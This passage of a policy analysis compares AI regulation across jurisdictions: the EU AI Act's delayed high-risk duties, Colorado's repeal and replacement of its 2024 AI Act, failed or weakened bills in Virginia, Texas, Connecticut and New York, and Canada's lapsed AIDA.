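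The delay also permanently exempts more systems. The 2024 Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. Moving the date extends this exemption to stand-alone systems that enter the market during the additional 16 months. The amendment also clarifies that selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If a developer sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it can still sell the tool to private employers in 2031 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption may matter less for software that developers update often, depending on how strictly authorities interpret "significant" changes.

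Outright repeal would be harder than withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, because Parliament and the Council would both have to agree, and in 2026 both restored duties that the Commission had wanted to drop. But a delay can give opponents time to organise, and Colorado's legislators postponed their AI law before replacing it. The Commission is also reviewing the combined burden of all the EU's digital laws, which could lead to further amendments before December 2027.

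CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several of the technical standards were not expected until April 2027. That would leave about seven months for the Commission to review them and for companies to apply them. The amending law sets no deadline for the standards, though the Commission has been drafting interim guidelines in case they are late. If neither the standards nor the guidelines are ready, companies can ask for a second delay on the same grounds as the first.

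## Colorado's AI Act: repealed before it took effect

Colorado regulated high-risk AI systems a month before the EU did, when Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024. The act covered many of the same decisions as the EU's high-risk chapter, such as hiring and lending, but focused on one harm, discrimination. Legislators postponed the act, then replaced it with one that has almost none of its preventive duties.

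### What the 2024 law required

As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to any AI system that made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected a person's access to, or the price or terms of, education, work, credit, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. To count as a substantial factor, an AI output only had to help someone make the decision and be capable of changing the result.

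From 1 February 2026, the act would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age, sex or disability. Because the definition included impact, a company could be responsible for discrimination it never intended. For instance, a credit model that isn't given applicants' race may still reject more people of one race because it uses data on where they live.

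Deployers had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. They also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to analyse foreseeable risks of discrimination, describe the steps taken against them, and list any metrics the deployer used to judge the system's performance. A separate yearly review had to check that the system was not causing discrimination. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Developers had a similar duty and also had to warn every deployer they knew of.

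The act gave companies an incentive to do this work. If a company met all the act's requirements, a court would presume it had used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and he could demand a deployer's impact assessments without waiting for a complaint.

### Two years of attempted repairs

The bill passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, with half a dozen House Democrats opposed, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Some technology companies and trade groups asked Polis to veto it. He signed it, but wrote in a letter that he had reservations and that industry leaders and others should use the time before the start date to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as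 He Urges Changes* (2024). Forman, Glasser and Shah, in *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, quote him urging legislators to "significantly improve" the law. The letter gave companies a reason to keep lobbying and little reason to spend money preparing for duties the governor wanted to change.

Legislators tried and failed to amend the act in their regular 2025 session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supported the original act. Polis called a special session that August, partly to reconsider the law. Legislators again could not agree on the duties, so they postponed the start date to 30 June 2026, StateScoop reports.

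Polis also set up a working group, which delivered a draft framework in March 2026. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes several features that later became law, including a notice after an adverse outcome, a single combined notice for credit decisions and a requirement to keep records for three years. In late April, legislators still had not introduced a bill based on the framework, and their session was due to end in mid-May.

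By then Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, had also challenged the act in court, suing Attorney General Phil Weiser on 9 April. xAI made six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). One argument was that developing an AI model is a form of expression.

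The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. It argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination did exclude AI that a company used solely to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

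Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to pause the case because legislators might soon change the law. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred the state from investigating or penalising violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company had not yet filed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). He did not rule on whether the act was constitutional.

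Legislators introduced SB 26-189 four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The working group had published its framework before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain the new law's basic design. But it may have discouraged legislators from keeping a duty to prevent discrimination, which was the lawsuit's main target.

### What legislators removed and what they kept

The Colorado General Assembly replaced the AI Act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The new law covers most of the same fields but drops legal services.

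| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial changes | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, tests for bias and steps to reduce it | Uses, data, known limitations and instructions |
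| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's role, types and sources of data | The AI's role within 30 days, with details of the data and software on request |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
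| Contracts that shift liability for discrimination | No rule | Void in most cases |

The four duties that disappeared entirely all concerned discrimination across many decisions, while those that survived mostly concern a single decision about one person. Someone who is refused can learn that software played a part and challenge her own data, but she cannot tell from one refusal whether the software treats people like her worse than others. A deployer can look for such a pattern by comparing thousands of outcomes, but the new law drops the 2024 act's requirement that it do so.

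Developers also have to tell their customers less. The 2024 act required them to describe how they had tested a system for discrimination and examined their training data for bias. They now have to disclose only "known" limitations and risks, whereas the 2024 act also covered reasonably foreseeable ones. A developer that never tests for bias may therefore have less to disclose than one that does.

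The new law expanded some consumer rights. It sets a 30-day deadline for the explanation and lets people ask which product the deployer used and who developed it. It counts a materially worse price or pay offer as an adverse outcome if the difference is likely to limit access to the service or opportunity. It also defines "meaningful human review", which the earlier act did not. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the software.

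The new law narrows or drops some exemptions but widens the one for health care. The 2024 act treated banks as compliant if their supervisors examined them under AI rules at least as strict as its own, and the new law has no equivalent. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms remain exempt when they sell insurance, but not when they hire staff. The new law also drops an exemption for most work on contracts with the US Departments of Commerce and Defense and NASA. The 2024 act exempted hospitals and others covered by federal health-privacy law only for certain recommendations that were not high-risk. The new law exempts them from most of its duties, except in employment and in some decisions about financial assistance.

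One disclosure duty moved to another statute. The 2024 act required companies to tell people when they were talking to an AI system, unless this was obvious. SB 26-189 omits that duty, but a separate Colorado chatbot law, which Polis signed in 2026, requires operators to disclose that users are not talking to a human, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

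### A refused loan

An online lender with 200 employees and no banking licence buys software that estimates each applicant's risk of default. The lender automatically refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 8 per cent. A nurse in Denver applies to borrow $15,000. Her credit file wrongly includes another person's missed payments, so the software puts her risk at 11 per cent instead of 5, and the lender refuses the loan.

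The 2024 act would have required the lender to tell her, before the decision, that it was using the software and for what purpose. After refusing her, it would have had to give its main reasons, explain how far the software had contributed, and name the types and sources of data it had used. The missed payments would probably have appeared among the reasons. She could then have corrected the error and, if human review was technically feasible, appealed to a person.

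The lender would also have had duties invisible to her. Its yearly review might have shown, for example, that the software refused applicants over 60 twice as often as younger people with the same income and payment history. If that amounted to unlawful discrimination, the lender would have had to report it to the attorney general within 90 days, even if nobody had complained.

Under the 2026 act, a prominent link on the application page is enough to tell the applicant about the software. Within 30 days of refusing her, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in it, explain her rights, and tell her how to request more information. If she asks, the lender must name the software and its developer and list the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied that information.

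The new law does not require the lender to give its main reasons for refusing a loan. That matters little to the nurse, because federal credit law already requires lenders to give the specific reasons or tell applicants how to get them. The new law lets lenders use the federal notice to comply with both laws if it contains everything Colorado requires. A rejected job applicant usually has no such federal right, so she loses more without the state requirement.

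The nurse has a right to have the missed payments corrected, but not the 11 per cent figure, because the act excludes scores and predictions. To get a new decision she needs the human review, which the lender must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that makes many small loans might argue that paying trained staff to reconsider each refusal would cost too much.

No provision now requires the lender to check whether it refuses older applicants more often. Those applicants could still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new act helps them by stating that a developer as well as a deployer can be liable for a discriminatory decision, and that courts must divide responsibility between them according to fault. If a court awarded $500,000 and found the developer 60 per cent at fault, the developer would owe $300,000 and the lender $200,000.

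The new law voids any clause in a software contract that makes the lender cover whatever the developer owes, unless the lender used the software in a way the developer had not intended and the developer had supplied the required documents. Either company can still buy insurance. The 2024 act had no rule on these contracts, so a developer with enough bargaining power could have passed the cost of its own discrimination to its customers.

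### Whether the old duties were workable

Companies complained that the 2024 act would be expensive and would slow innovation, and supporters of the rewrite accepted part of this. Senate President James Coleman, a sponsor of the new bill, called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original act and its replacement, so the rewrite did not come only from the act's opponents.

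The old standard was hard to apply, especially for a company that bought its software from someone else. Suppose a firm with 60 employees uses software to screen 100 men and 100 women for jobs in a year, and the software passes 30 men and 24 women. The firm cannot easily tell whether the software is biased, because chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly a third of the time even if the software treated both groups alike. The firm could ask the developer for test results from a larger group, but those applicants might differ from its own.

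The presumption of reasonable care did not remove the uncertainty about how to comply. To qualify for the presumption, a company had to follow the rest of the act, including the requirement for a risk programme, and that programme also had to be "reasonable" given the company's size and the systems it used.

The act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from having a risk programme or doing their own impact assessment, provided that they used the system as intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on any suitable assessment from the developer. They still had to take reasonable care and notify consumers. Legislators worried about a firm with 60 employees could have raised the limit to 250, for example. Instead they abolished the duties for companies of every size, including large ones that could have afforded to comply.

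Vagueness is also a poor explanation for some of the deletions, because businesses objected to the work the act required as well as the uncertainty. The act listed what an impact assessment had to contain and set a fixed 90-day deadline for reporting discrimination, although deciding whether unlawful discrimination had occurred could be difficult. It also let the attorney general write rules to clarify both duties. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* counts the assessments, the risk programmes and the duty of reasonable care among the old law's most controversial elements.

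EPIC objected that the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements, exempted many of the industries likely to use these systems, and left people unable to sue companies that violate their rights under the act. The objection about safety and testing is the strongest, because the new law did not replace the assessments. The objection about exemptions is fair for health care but less so for banks. The objection about lawsuits applies equally to the 2024 act, which also ruled out private suits.

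Enforcement may be limited under the new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks it can be fixed and the company did not act knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Under the 2024 act, a company that cured a violation could escape liability only if it had found the problem through its own testing, review or user feedback and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework, but the new cure period requires neither.

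### The unfinished rules and the unfinished lawsuit

The new law has vague terms of its own. It applies only if software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output affects the outcome and is more than a minor factor. The act lets the attorney general clarify this phrase, and requires him to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The law is due to start the same day. The act does not make that date conditional on the rules being complete, although Davis Polk writes that it is.

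Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August. They extend duties to midstream developers, according to Byte Back (2026). The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offers two definitions of a minor factor. Under one, a factor is minor only if its effect is trivial or incidental. Under the other, it is minor if it is not substantial, as may happen when other information played a much larger part.

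The choice of definition could decide whether the nurse has any rights under the act. If a loan officer had seen her 11 per cent score, read her bank statements and refused her, both definitions would create a presumption that the software influenced the decision. Under the first, the lender could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the officer had recorded a judgement before seeing the score. Under the second, it could point to the officer's expertise, authority to decide and independent review of the bank statements, as long as the statements supported a refusal. If the rebuttal succeeded, the lender would owe her no explanation or review under the act. The second definition would also exclude some software that the 2024 act covered, because that act required only that an output assist the decision and be capable of changing it.

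The department has also asked whether developers should have to disclose which tests they performed, or state that they performed none. Such a rule would restore some of the information that legislators removed in May.

Both sides pressed for changes at the hearing on 26 October. EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Technology, banking and other business groups complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and when the duties begin. The department had kept the January date in its revised draft of 6 October but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, according to Crenshaw's comments for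 the Chamber (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind the department. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the compliance deadline in *A view from DC* and noted that the law has no exemption based on company size.

The lawsuit may delay enforcement further. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. xAI's deadline to request an injunction or amend its complaint is unclear. HR Dive (2026) reported that the April order gave the company 28 days to do so once Colorado adopted either new rules or new legislation. If so, the 28 days began in May, when SB 26-189 was signed. But the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado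 (2026) refers to "implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace or amend SB24-205", which may mean that the 28 days start only when Weiser adopts rules under the new law.

If xAI's time limit does run from the adoption of the rules, and Weiser adopts them on the last permitted day, xAI will have until 29 January 2027. It has less to challenge than it did in April, because the new law omits the duty to prevent unintentional discrimination and the diversity exemption, the two provisions behind the Justice Department's equal protection claim. EPIC thinks some or all of the claims may now be moot, though the remaining disclosure duties could still raise free-speech questions. If the suspension covers the new law too, companies will have to meet those duties from 1 January, but Colorado will not be able to penalise violations until two weeks after the court rules on an injunction.

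## Virginia, Texas, Connecticut and New York: four other ways to lose a provision

Colorado's legislators enacted duties on high-risk AI and then repealed most of them. In three other states, bills regulating companies' use of AI lost their main provisions before becoming law. Virginia's governor vetoed the bill, the sponsor of the Texas bill rewrote it, and in Connecticut the provisions were dropped after a veto threat. New York's governor vetoed a much lighter bill that would only have required companies to display a short notice.

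### Virginia: a milder version of Colorado's act

Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat and former technology lawyer, sponsored HB 2094, which was due to take effect on 1 July 2026. The text, in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025), closely resembles Colorado's 2024 act. It included a duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and a similar presumption in favour of companies that followed its more specific rules. Deployers would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment before using a high-risk system to make important decisions about people, and another assessment before using a significantly updated version.

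Maldonado's bill was narrower than Colorado's act. It covered a system only if the output was the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning the company used the output without human involvement or without meaningful consideration by a person. Colorado's act could also cover software that only assisted a human decision. The Virginia bill probably would not have applied to a lender whose loan officers weighed each risk score against the applicant's bank statements.

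Under the bill, a company would have had to explain an adverse decision, and let the person correct their data and appeal, only if it had relied on personal data that the person had not supplied. This would have covered someone refused a loan because of an error in their credit file, but not a job applicant rejected on the basis of their own CV. The bill listed access to employment among the decisions it covered, but its definition of a consumer excluded people acting "in a commercial or employment context", so a company might also have argued that the bill did not protect job applicants.

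The bill had no equivalent of Colorado's duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, and it exempted many banks, insurers and health-care providers. Under another clause, nothing in the bill restricted a company's ability to provide a product or service "specifically requested by a consumer". A lender could have claimed that this described every loan, although the bill required courts to read exemptions narrowly. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and the maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful.

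The concessions did not win over business, and they lost the bill support among consumer advocates. Observers considered the bill friendlier to business than Colorado's act, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025), yet the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto on the day the Senate passed it. EPIC had supported Colorado's act but opposed Virginia's bill. It welcomed the veto in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), arguing that loopholes would have made the law "almost meaningless in practice". The bill had passed the House of Delegates by 51 votes to 47 and the Senate by 21 to 19, according to Plural's *HB 2094* (2025), so an override was never likely.

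Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. In the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he argued that existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and the use of data, and that a "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry. He also said the burden would fall hardest on small firms and start-ups without large compliance departments. He did not single out any particular duty.

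The point about small firms was fair, because HB 2094 had no equivalent of Colorado's exemption for small deployers. But a Virginia governor can return a bill with proposed amendments, so Youngkin could have proposed such an exemption. His point about existing law was weaker. Discrimination law lets people sue over a biased decision but generally does not make a company look for bias before it starts using the software, whereas HB 2094 would have.

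### A new governor and a federal threat

Democrats won full control of Virginia's government in November 2025, which ended the prospect of another Republican veto. Maldonado told the law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) that she would bring back a version of HB 2094 limited to health care, with some form of impact assessment. She was more cautious about audits, because too few people knew how to audit AI systems.

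In late 2025, before the legislature met, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia was due to receive almost $1.5 billion from the broadband programme. According to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026), legislators whose AI bills failed cited the order and the risk to this money as the main reasons.

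Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, said an AI bill could advance only if it did not conflict with the order or the state's privacy law and did not cost the state much. He also thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, so the federal threat was not his only reason for stopping them. His committee postponed until 2027 a Senate bill that would have made health insurers disclose how they used AI to manage claims. Cardinal News (2026) reports that the House also postponed a bill on children's use of chatbots, which the Senate had passed by 39 votes to 1. That bill would have required companies to report incidents to the attorney general and allowed injured people to sue.

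Hayes's own bill on outside checks was reduced to a feasibility study before it became law. As introduced, it would have created state licences for independent organisations that assess whether AI systems meet standards for preventing injury and property damage, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead directs a commission led by Hayes to evaluate whether such licensing is feasible.

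### Texas: from reasonable care to intent

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House, introduced the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act in December 2024 as HB 1709. Pluribus News reports that it borrowed heavily from Colorado's act. The bill required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It also placed duties on deployers and on distributors, which supply systems that others have built.

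Technology companies and free-market groups objected to HB 1709. Capriglione at first defended the bill, telling Pluribus News that Texans had "valid reasons" to demand accountability, including over algorithmic bias. But on 14 March 2025 he filed a replacement with the same name, HB 149, which removed many of the requirements on private developers, deployers and distributors, according to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025). HB 1709 never got out of committee, while HB 149 passed the House 146 to 3, according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025).

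| | HB 1709 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | Businesses and state agencies | Government use of AI |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on systems developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Specific rules for high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| Small businesses | Exempt | No exemption |
| Outcome | Died in committee | In force since 1 January 2026 |

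Capriglione made the cuts by filing a second bill, so they do not appear in the amendments to HB 149. Someone who followed only HB 149 from its filing to the governor's signature would not learn that its sponsor had wanted a duty of care three months earlier.

The clause that replaced this duty forbids developing or deploying an AI system with "intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", as quoted in *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) by the advocacy group TCAI. Under the clause, disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Disparate impact means a practice disadvantages one group more than another, whatever its purpose.

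Suppose a developer sells recruitment software that marks applicants down for gaps in their work history. It rejects 30 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men, partly because more of the women have taken time off to raise children. Under HB 1709, the state could have argued that a careful developer would have foreseen this and tested for it. Under HB 149, the state has to show that somebody meant to discriminate. The rejection rates are not enough to show this, so the state would need further evidence, such as an email in which a manager asked for software that would screen out mothers.

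The intent clause may add little to existing law, because it covers only discrimination that state or federal law already forbids. It could still help against a developer that deliberately builds a discriminatory product for others to use. But biased software more often results from poor data or careless design, which the duty of care was meant to address. The clause also exempts insurers and financial institutions, which must follow their own industries' laws instead, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor*.

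HB 149 also bans government bodies from using AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or characteristics in ways that affect their rights or opportunities. Capriglione added a ban on using AI to infringe constitutional rights. These bans require little of a company that doesn't intend to do such things, whereas HB 1709 would have required even well-meaning developers to look for problems.

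Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June 2025, while Congress was considering restrictions on state AI laws. In a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he wrote that it was unclear what federal law would say. If it prohibited states from enforcing such rules, he would tell state agencies to make sure Texas did not lose federal funding. The bill had already lost its most demanding duties by then, so the federal threat explains less of the weakening in Texas than in Virginia.

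### Connecticut: a threatened veto, then a joint bill

Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, a Democrat, blocked SB 2 in both 2024 and 2025 without vetoing it. The 2025 bill would have required companies to publicly disclose their use of AI. CT Mirror (2025) reports that the Senate passed it, but the House did not take it up after Lamont threatened a veto. He feared the bill would damage the state's technology sector.

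A veto threat leaves less evidence than a veto because the governor does not have to publish a message defending the decision, and House leaders who don't hold a vote don't have to say which provision they would have changed. Lamont's concern about the technology sector could apply to almost any duty in the bill. The provisions legislators enacted in 2025 made deepfake revenge pornography a crime and funded AI education, including $500,000 for an online academy, but placed no general duties on businesses.

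In 2026 Lamont helped write the bill, SB 5, with Attorney General William Tong and Senator James Maroney, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). It passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026), and Lamont signed it in late May.

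Connecticut's new law requires disclosure when employers use AI to make decisions about workers. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, write that these employment rules do not require risk assessments or internal governance, and that the law does not address algorithmic discrimination. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, tells companies in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) that they must carry out risk assessments and set up governance programmes. Its advice may cover the whole act, whereas Marmor and colleagues discuss the employment rules specifically.

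The employment duties apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027, so an employer that starts using a screening tool in September 2027 may be able to keep using it without making the disclosures. The EU's delay similarly exempts older high-risk systems. The attorney general has sole power to enforce most of the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

SB 5 is stricter on other subjects. It bars companies from offering children chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. Like California's SB 53, but unlike New York's RAISE Act, it also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Lamont accepted a ban on one kind of product a year after resisting a disclosure duty for businesses in general. The ban addressed a specific danger to children and would not affect most employers.

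A federal threat to withhold money does not by itself determine what a state will do. Connecticut's legislators faced the same executive order as Virginia's and passed a broad law anyway. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026) presents the act as a response to federal inaction.

### New York: a notice about accuracy

In April 2024, the magazine City & State reported that Meta's chatbot was inventing stories of sexual harassment by New York state legislators. Two of those falsely accused, Assembly member Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, responded with a bill requiring chatbots to warn users about errors. Vanel's office checked eight common chatbots and found that only half gave consistent warnings, according to City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* (2024).

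The first version passed the Senate but ran out of time in the Assembly, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill*. Vanel introduced the next version, A 3411, in January 2025, and both chambers had passed it almost unanimously by 9 March 2026.

Legislators lightened the duty but greatly increased the penalty when they revised the New York State Assembly's *Warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025) into its final text, *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025).

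| | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| What users must be told | Outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | Outputs "may be inaccurate" |
| How | A conspicuous warning designed to inform users consistently | A clear and conspicuous notice |
| Maximum penalty | $25 per user or $100,000, whichever is lower, for each year | $1,000 per user for each instance, with no cap |
| Maximum for 1,000 users, one instance each | $25,000 | $1 million |
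| Maximum for 1 million users, one instance each | $100,000 | $1 billion |

The higher penalty appeared in an intermediate version that still had the original wording, so it was not simply added in exchange for a softer duty. It gave companies a reason to fight a requirement that many of them could have met by displaying a one-line warning. ChatGPT already displayed one, but Grok's appeared only in its terms of service.

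### The trade groups' case

A 3411 applied to any "owner, licensee or operator" of a generative AI system, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a small number of frontier developers. It would have covered a bank with a customer-service chatbot, a studio that used AI to make images, and a company whose staff used an internal writing tool. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, and that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor.

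The American Fintech Council (2026), which represents financial technology companies and banks, asked for a veto on 11 August. It called the bill a "one-size-fits-all notice" and argued that customers would either stop noticing the warning or distrust correct information about their accounts. It also asked how a company should "display" a notice on a telephone line, where an AI agent might have to repeat it before every answer. The Business Council objected in *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* that the bill covered internal tools and that the penalties did not depend on harm.

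Two weeks after the fintech group's letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent its own. CCIA (2026) complained that the bill did not define "inappropriate" or "consistently", but legislators had removed both words before passing it in March. Its complaint about penalties did apply to the final text, which counted each user as a separate violation "for each instance" but left unclear whether an instance was a conversation or a single question.

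CCIA also objected on First Amendment grounds. The amendment limits the government's power to make people speak ("compelled speech") as well as its power to silence them, but courts have generally given states more freedom to make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell. CCIA claimed that courts have allowed mandatory warning labels only where the science is beyond dispute, as with cigarettes.

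That claim is too broad if it extends to factual notices about software. New York already requires companies that personalise prices to tell customers that an algorithm set the price using their data. A federal district court found this law constitutional, although an appeal was pending in March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). A statement that a chatbot's answers may be wrong is also factual, and few developers would deny it.

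The objection is stronger for AI-generated fiction and art. It is unclear what would make a song or fantasy landscape inaccurate, so the state would have made its creator attach a message with no clear meaning. The bill made no exception for such work.

### The veto and what it shows about disclosure

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the veto on 20 November 2026. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" to generative systems regardless of context. She added that it might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges" because it would apply to artistic and expressive content not meant to be factual.

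Her main criticism was the same as the fintech group's, and both used the phrase "one-size-fits-all". The phrase is too common to prove that she took it from the letter. The criticism was reasonable, but it was a reason to narrow the bill. Legislators could have limited the notice to systems that answer factual questions, excluded internal tools and written a separate rule for voice. The fintech group had itself proposed focusing on general-purpose systems, though it also wanted an exemption for ordinary customer service that would have covered many of its members.

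Hochul could have made such changes through a chapter amendment, as she had when she rewrote the RAISE Act. She negotiated chapter amendments for at least five of the other bills she decided that week, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026). The constitutional argument does not explain the different treatment either. The trade association NetChoice (2025) had made the same compelled-speech objection to the RAISE Act, which requires developers to publish far more than one sentence, and Hochul signed that act after rewriting it.

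A 3411 is the clearest evidence that disclosure duties can fail politically. Connecticut's SB 2 and Virginia's bill on health insurers also failed, though they relied wholly or partly on disclosure. The frontier laws let each developer describe its own practices, and they apply to a few large companies that already publish much of the information. A 3411 prescribed the message and applied to businesses across the economy, so it drew broad opposition even though the duty on each company was light.

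The public benefit was also uncertain. A general notice would have warned users to be careful without helping them identify wrong answers, and people often stop reading warnings they see constantly. Vanel had argued in 2024 that users should at least understand that the systems are "not perfect". He told Campbell that he had worked with the industry on flexible wording and hoped to reach a compromise with Hochul in 2027.

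Four days after announcing the veto, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). The ban is much stricter than a notice, but it covers only one kind of product and protects children.

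## Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act: a bill ended by the calendar

Canada's government proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), on 16 June 2022, almost two years before Colorado and the EU adopted theirs. AIDA was the last of three parts of Bill C-27. The other two would have replaced the privacy rules for businesses and set up a tribunal for privacy penalties. When the session of Parliament ended on 6 January 2025, the bill was still in its first committee, and members had not voted on any of AIDA's individual duties.

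### Duties for systems nobody had defined

AIDA would have put most of its duties on whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" system. It would have required them to take measures against harm and biased output, check that the measures worked, and publish a plain-language description of the system. They would also have had to notify the industry minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm to someone's health, property or finances, as the law firm BLG (2022) explained. The bill separately prohibited making an AI system available if its use caused serious harm, according to the official summary in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

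The bill left the criteria for high-impact systems to regulations, which the cabinet would write after Parliament had passed the law. According to the debates on openparliament.ca, Green Party leader Elizabeth May complained in March 2023 that the definition was a tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?"

The government chose this design because AI was changing quickly and the cabinet can amend regulations without going back to Parliament. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* called the framework a "first step towards a new regulatory system". But a company that sold recruitment software could not tell from the bill whether the law would apply to it or what compliance would cost, and a civil liberties group could not tell whether the law would cover facial recognition.

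Both had reason to assume the worst about duties the government had not yet written, and neither could ask it to soften or strengthen a particular one. Canada's minister had much less to bargain with than Senator Wiener in California, who could offer to drop the perjury clause or the new regulator.

### The amendments of November 2023

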